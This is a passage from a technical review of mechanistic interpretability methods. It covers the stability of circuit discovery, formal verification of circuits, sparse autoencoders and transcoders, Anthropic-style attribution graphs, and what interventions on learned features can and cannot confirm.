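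If a model supports several equally good circuits, more data will not identify one as the correct circuit. An unstable search is a different problem because it may come from a small dataset or a noisy estimate, which researchers can improve.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues measured instability by changing the prompts and repeating the EAP-IG search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The table averages the results over models and tasks.

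| Change to the prompts | Shared edges | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the dataset with replacement | 56% | 44% |
| Generating new datasets | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 80% | 15% |

Resampling a dataset changed the circuits more than replacing it did, which is surprising. A resampled dataset repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals, so it has less variety. The reduced variety alone is unlikely to explain the results for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, where circuits from resampled data disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with only 15% for circuits from new datasets. The original and new datasets probably differ in other ways. The last row leaves out subject–verb agreement, the task on which the Llama circuits did worst, so its low rate of disagreement is not directly comparable with the rates in the other rows.

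A more serious limitation is that many of these circuits are tiny and do not work. Across seven settings for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Two of them, with six and nine edges, shared only one edge. The choice of settings therefore matters, but neither circuit explains the behaviour, so their small overlap is weak evidence that a good circuit would be just as unstable.

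GPT-2 small is a fairer test because its circuits mostly work. Circuits found from resampled data disagreed with the model on only 11% of IOI prompts and 8% of subject–verb agreement prompts. On average, they shared 67% of their edges for IOI and all of their edges for subject–verb agreement, so some instability remains, but it depends heavily on the task.

Part of the variation comes from the gradient estimates. An edge's exact effect already differs from prompt to prompt, and EAP's estimates vary even more relative to their size, with a standard deviation that often exceeds the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this uncertainty. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. Edges far above the cut-off will then almost always stay in the circuit, but edges close to it may enter or leave with each new sample.

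The pattern across settings fits this explanation. Méloux and colleagues combined different estimators, ablations, averaging methods and pruning rules to produce 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits. Of those, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and 7 in more than 80%. The edge from the eleventh MLP layer to the logits appeared in 91.5%. A researcher could reasonably trust those seven edges more than the hundreds that appear less often, though the effects of the seven still need an exact test.

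The circuit also depends on how the prompts are corrupted. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted them by adding random noise to the token embeddings, changing the strength of the noise changed the circuit. The model has to recover from a larger disturbance when the noise is stronger, so some of the difference comes from measuring a different task rather than from an error in the discovery method.

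### What a proof can guarantee

All of these tests rely on a finite set of prompts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural network verification, which can prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous region. Their guarantee for inputs requires that

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every input *z* within a chosen distance of a test example. Here *f*_G(*z*) is the model's output, *f*_C is the circuit's output with everything outside it fixed at the values α, and δ is the largest difference allowed.

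To prove this, Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verifier then checks whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. If none does, the guarantee holds. For a guarantee about ablation, they give the model and the circuit separate inputs and set the activations outside the circuit to those the model produces on its own input. The proof then covers every replacement activation that inputs in the region can produce, instead of a single mean or sampled value.

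If each of the circuit's logits is guaranteed to be within δ of the model's, and δ is less than half the gap between the model's two highest logits, the circuit must choose the same answer as the model, even when that answer is wrong.

#### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues also prove what a search can promise about a circuit's size. They illustrate this with six components whose outputs a final exclusive-or combines. With inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the components compute:

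- *v*₁ = *x*₂
- *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁
- *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂
- *v*₆ = *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, so any value combined with itself disappears. The output of the whole network is therefore *x*₂.

| Guarantee | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
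| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | *v*₁ |

The locally minimal circuit shows why testing parts one at a time is not enough. Removing *v*₂ or *v*₃ alone makes the answer wrong, but their effects cancel, so *v*₁ gives the right answer by itself when both are removed. This could not happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit always left it faithful. That is not generally true of language models, because adding a head that works against the right answer can make a circuit less faithful.

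The example also shows that a circuit can be proven faithful without being the only faithful one. The circuit made of *v*₁ and the one made of *v*₂ and *v*₄ both match the network on every possible input, but they compute the answer differently.

#### The cost of a guarantee

Stronger guarantees require more calls to the verifier. For a graph with *n* parts, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in roughly log *n* calls. It starts with a faithful circuit and an unfaithful one and repeatedly halves the difference until they differ by a single part. Finding a locally minimal circuit requires repeated passes through the parts until no more can be removed, which can take on the order of *n*² calls. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the binary search takes about 15 calls, while the repeated passes take about a billion in the worst case. Each call is a proof, which takes far more computation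 than running the model.

Verification can give exact answers for piecewise-linear networks, but verifiers often calculate bounds on the output instead to save time. If those bounds are loose, the verifier may fail to confirm a circuit that meets the limit, and the search then keeps parts it could have removed.

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on image models. It certified circuits over whole regions of input, whereas tiny changes to an image could break the circuits they found by sampling. Such a guarantee suits images, because a slightly altered image is still an image, but most points near a word's embedding do not correspond to any word. A proof about that region would cover many inputs the model never receives but not ordinary changes such as replacing one name with another.

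### Choosing a check

No single check covers all of these problems, and a circuit can pass one and fail the next.

| Concern | Check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit misses the model's mistakes | Measure agreement separately on right and wrong answers, and compare pairs with similar margins | Whether the circuit makes each mistake for the same reason |
| It fails on a few prompts | Inspect the worst cases and bound a high percentile | Prompts of a kind that nobody sampled |
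| Another circuit works equally well | Run each circuit under every condition, keeping only its own edges | Which of the working circuits the intact model relies on |
| The search is unstable | Repeat it on resampled prompts and with other settings | Errors that recur in every run |
| Small changes to the input or the ablation break the circuit | Formal verification | Other circuits with the same guarantee, and inputs outside the region |

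Separating right answers from wrong ones is the easiest check to add, because it uses outputs that the faithfulness test already produced. The only difficulty is collecting enough mistakes to measure error agreement reliably. Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks for this reason, since the models made only five and seven errors on them.

Repeating a search takes much more computation. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 circuits, or roughly ten GPU-hours each. They recommend keeping the edges that most runs select, using at least three runs, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Gradient methods take far less time per run, but repeating them does not remove systematic errors in their estimates.

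## Circuits made of learned features

A circuit of heads and neurons shows which parts of a model produce a behaviour, but most heads and neurons are hard to describe in words. A neuron may respond to many unrelated things, and a head may do different jobs in different texts. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. Some researchers therefore train a separate network to express the activations as combinations of features, which are directions that ideally each represent one concept, such as "plural noun". They then look for a circuit among the features. These circuits are easier to interpret, but the features only approximate the activations they replace, which adds a source of error that circuits of heads don't have.

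### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation *x* as

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \epsilon$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, *b* is a constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, which is what the SAE fails to capture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so only a small share of features are active at any one token.

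An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model, but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder approximates the computation of an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, also through sparsely active features. To trace one SAE feature's influence on another across an MLP layer, a researcher has to estimate how the influence passes through the layer's activation functions. A transcoder replaces those functions, so one feature's direct influence on the next is a product of weights.

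### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (formally published in 2025), looked for the features that Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, and treated each feature at each token position as a component. Attribution patching extends easily to features, because the slope for a feature is the activation's gradient taken along the feature's direction:

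$$\text{estimated effect of feature } i = (f'_i - f_i)\; v_i^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

If a feature's activation falls from 3 to 0 when "The parents" becomes "The parent", and the slope along the feature's direction is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2.

On 30 prompts, these estimates were mostly close to the exact effects, but too small for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore switched to integrated gradients with ten steps, which was considerably more accurate. Zhang and Wang point out that the SAE's encoder is also nonlinear and so adds another source of error, though they did not measure this error. It probably matters most for edges between features, since the encoder may have zero gradient for a feature that is off in the clean run.

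#### The reconstruction error as a component

SAE errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, which was too much to ignore, so Marks and colleagues kept each error term in the graph as a separate component with its own estimated effect.

The gradient calculation holds the error fixed while a feature varies. The features and the error add up to the original activation, so recomputing the error after a feature changed would cancel the change exactly, and every feature would appear to have no effect.

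An error term is a whole vector with no known meaning, so a circuit that relies on error terms is only partly explained. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms, the model's performance fell sharply. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP layers reduced performance less.

#### How well the circuits score

Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit with its mean at the same token position. They left everything before layer 2 intact, because early components respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. Fewer than 100 features and error terms recovered most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half. The comparison somewhat favors the feature circuits, since one error term can carry far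 more information than one neuron.

Their completeness test differs from the one Wang and colleagues applied to the IOI circuit. It ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running, and the ideal score is 0. Removing a few features destroyed the behaviour, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. A score near 0 shows that the model needs the circuit, but the circuit may still lack other necessary parts, such as the second input of an AND gate.

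The circuit that Marks and colleagues explain in words has a much lower faithfulness, only 0.21, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. To keep the labelling manageable, they raised the threshold until 86 components remained for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". The resulting account is plausible: some features detect the subject's number, others detect the start of the relative clause, and later ones promote singular or plural verbs. The circuit's faithfulness is well below the average for circuits of similar size, so sentences with a relative clause may need more features than simpler ones.

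The labels were still useful for editing. Marks and colleagues trained a profession classifier on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, then removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 89%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%.

#### RelP and a better neuron baseline

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the search on three of the four sentence types with RelP, their relevance-based version of attribution patching. Its feature circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. RelP did better on neuron circuits, and on feature circuits without the attention and MLP error terms. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, where RelP was slightly better for SAEs on MLP outputs and no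 better for SAEs on the residual stream. For feature circuits, RelP's main advantage is therefore that it takes less computation.

The same paper weakens the case for using features. The "neurons" in the original comparison included the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons. Using the neurons inside the layer instead, just after the activation function, made circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP, about 200 of these neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. Small circuits aren't necessarily easy to interpret, though. People in the study by Marks and colleagues rated the interpretability of features from circuits at 62 out of 100 and neurons from circuits at 30, although that comparison also counted MLP outputs as neurons.

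### Attribution graphs and replacement models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took the idea further at Anthropic by building a version of the model whose MLP layers consist of features. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

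Here *ŷ*^ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ, *a*ᵏ contains the activations of the features that read from layer *k*, and *W*^{k→ℓ} contains the weights they use to write to layer ℓ. If many layers repeat the same step, a single cross-layer feature can represent all the repetitions. On one analogy prompt, this shortened the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

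Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives the replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still cites the 50% figure.

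Because half the predictions differ, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Run the replacement model with the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at the stored values.
3. At each layer and token position, add the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant error term.

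The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that decide whether each feature is active. An edge's value is the source feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the target. The values of all edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. The attribution graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. For one acronym prompt, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes.

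#### Exact on one prompt

On its own prompt, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder gets wrong, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points out. The match therefore doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate. A transcoder with no features would match exactly too, with every MLP output stored in the error terms.

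The difference becomes visible when something upstream changes. Suppose an MLP layer outputs a single number:

| | Original MLP | Transcoder | Transcoder plus fixed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| After an upstream change | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The two models agree perfectly on the prompt, but the change lowers the original model's output by 6 and the local replacement model's by 1. The edges in a graph are exact for the local replacement model. They also describe the original only if the two models respond to changes in the same way, which Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness.

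The usual quality scores for graphs don't measure this. The replacement score is the share of the input's influence that reaches the output through features alone, without error terms, and the completeness score gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are calculated from the graph alone, so they could be high even if the features produced the right output differently from the original model.

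### Checking the graphs on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. In one check, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed. The graphs' predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured changes. Both quantities were absolute values, so this check doesn't test whether the graphs correctly distinguish excitation from inhibition.

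In a broader check, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised squared error of about 0.4. They diverged quickly over later layers, especially in size, so a long path through a graph is weaker evidence than a short one. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the activations more accurately.

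Tests of individual graphs were more encouraging. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the last digit of 9+9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, instead of the 92 expected from 6+6. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which supports separate pathways, but the graph didn't fully predict the last digit.

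Some of the agreement is built into the method, because Ameisen and colleagues also froze the attention patterns during these interventions. A feature's direct effect on the next one therefore passes through the same fixed weights as in the graph, and they acknowledge that these direct edges are "nearly forced" to be confirmed. If the graph has feature A exciting B and B exciting C, the informative result is how suppressing A affects C.

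The researchers also chose the strength of each intervention by trial and error and usually picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the activation of the feature that promotes the letter "A" had only a minor effect on the answer, but multiplying the activation by −5 had a clear effect.

#### Prompts the graphs don't explain

Ameisen and colleagues describe several cases in which a graph misses the interesting part of the computation.

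| Behaviour | In the graph | Missing from the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a second "Aunt" with "Sally" | Edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer | Why the model attends to "Sally" (it also followed "Aunt") |
| Choosing option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended | Edges from "B" and the token after it | How the model recognises 1945 as correct |
| Refusing a request for malware in scrambled spelling | Mostly error terms on the scrambled words | What activates the refusal features |
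| Answering a question about a famous person | Active features only | The suppression of features for "can't answer" |
| Completing "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark" | Copenhagen features merged into layer 1 | Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other in later layers |

The first two failures follow from freezing attention. The graph shows what information a head moves, but not why the head attends where it does. The interventions can't reveal this omission because they freeze attention too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) accepts the same limitation in its graphs, made with the open-source tool circuit-tracer. It also traces only the 7,500 most influential features, so a feature ranked too low in this initial selection can't appear in the graph.

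A feature can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They therefore group related features by hand, which makes a graph easier to read but adds another judgement to test. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe.

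### Neurons in disguise

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) examined which transcoder features correspond to anything in the original MLP. They compared 13 open transcoders, each of which replaces a single layer, with the neurons of the original Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. These features are a minority of the total but account for over half of feature activity in late layers.

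Their main test compares Jacobians, the matrices describing how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP's, where 1 would be perfect. The neuron features alone had about the same alignment, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

The other features also depend heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 from one closely matched a feature in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. A circuit that runs through the remaining features might look quite different if someone retrained the transcoder, even with the same prompts and ablations.

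They also built a replacement model directly from neurons, keeping only the most active ones and applying a trained linear map to the result. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those of the transcoder models, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because the map was trained partly to match the original model's predictions, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct outputs with few active features. Without the map, the neurons did worse than transcoders, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found.

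Transcoders capture some concepts that single neurons don't. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to text containing the phrase, while almost no neurons did. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts as separate units.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence is weaker for attribution graphs of the kind Ameisen and colleagues make. In two small open cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to match neurons least, which suggests that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. They call this result preliminary. Jacobians also describe only the effects of small changes, so the study doesn't show how the features would behave under full ablation.

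### What an intervention on a feature can confirm

A model may not use a feature to produce a behaviour, even if the feature tracks a related concept and amplifying it changes the behaviour. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether a model uses such a feature, an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on names the model doesn't know. Ferrando and colleagues had found in 2025 that adding the feature's direction at about twice the size of the residual stream makes the model decline almost every question about such names. Che and Li reproduced this effect, but setting the feature to values it takes on real prompts barely changed how often the model declined. The larger intervention may work through pathways that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

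Che and Li therefore use only values observed on real prompts, in three tests:

- **Installation:** copy the feature's value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into a matched prompt that doesn't. This measures how far the feature is sufficient.
- **Removal:** copy the value the other way, to measure how much the behaviour depends on the feature.
- **Rescue:** disrupt the model at an earlier point, restore only the feature, and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

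Each result is a fraction of the natural difference, so it measures the size of the effect as well as whether there is one. Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown people and 10% of questions about known ones. If installing the feature raises the second rate to 15%, the feature has reproduced 5 of the 50 percentage points, or 0.1 of the natural difference. The fraction was small for the published feature. The same tests detected a clear effect for a direction that controls refusal, so they can detect an effect.

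Removal can miss redundant features, and rescue can miss features that the model needs together, just as noising and denoising miss different gates. Che and Li therefore measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction separating known from unknown names scored high on installation but low on removal and rescue, so it can produce much of the behaviour even though the model relies on it little.

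By this standard, many of the interventions that support attribution graphs show that features can control the model's behavior, not that the model uses them. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so even multiplying it by −1 gives it a value it can't take on any prompt. Setting it to zero, as in the check on 20 prompts, at least keeps it within its range.

The agreement features of Marks and colleagues did much better. Che and Li tested 147 of them on new nouns, and installing their values reproduced much of the natural logit difference between singular and plural verbs. But the result depended on how Che and Li wrote the values into the model. One method added each feature's direction in proportion to the requested change. The other adjusted the activation until the SAE's encoder output almost exactly the requested values. Both methods produced the right verb on nearly all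 pairs. The first matched the requested values less closely, but it reproduced much more of the logit difference and gave a stronger rescue.

This happens because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's list of feature values, and many different activations can give the same list. An intervention on a feature therefore tests a particular change to the activation, at particular layers and tokens. Even when every feature has a natural value, the combined activation may be one that no prompt produces. A successful intervention can confirm that the change affects the behaviour as predicted, but not that the model computes with that feature as a unit, because a different set of features could describe the same change.
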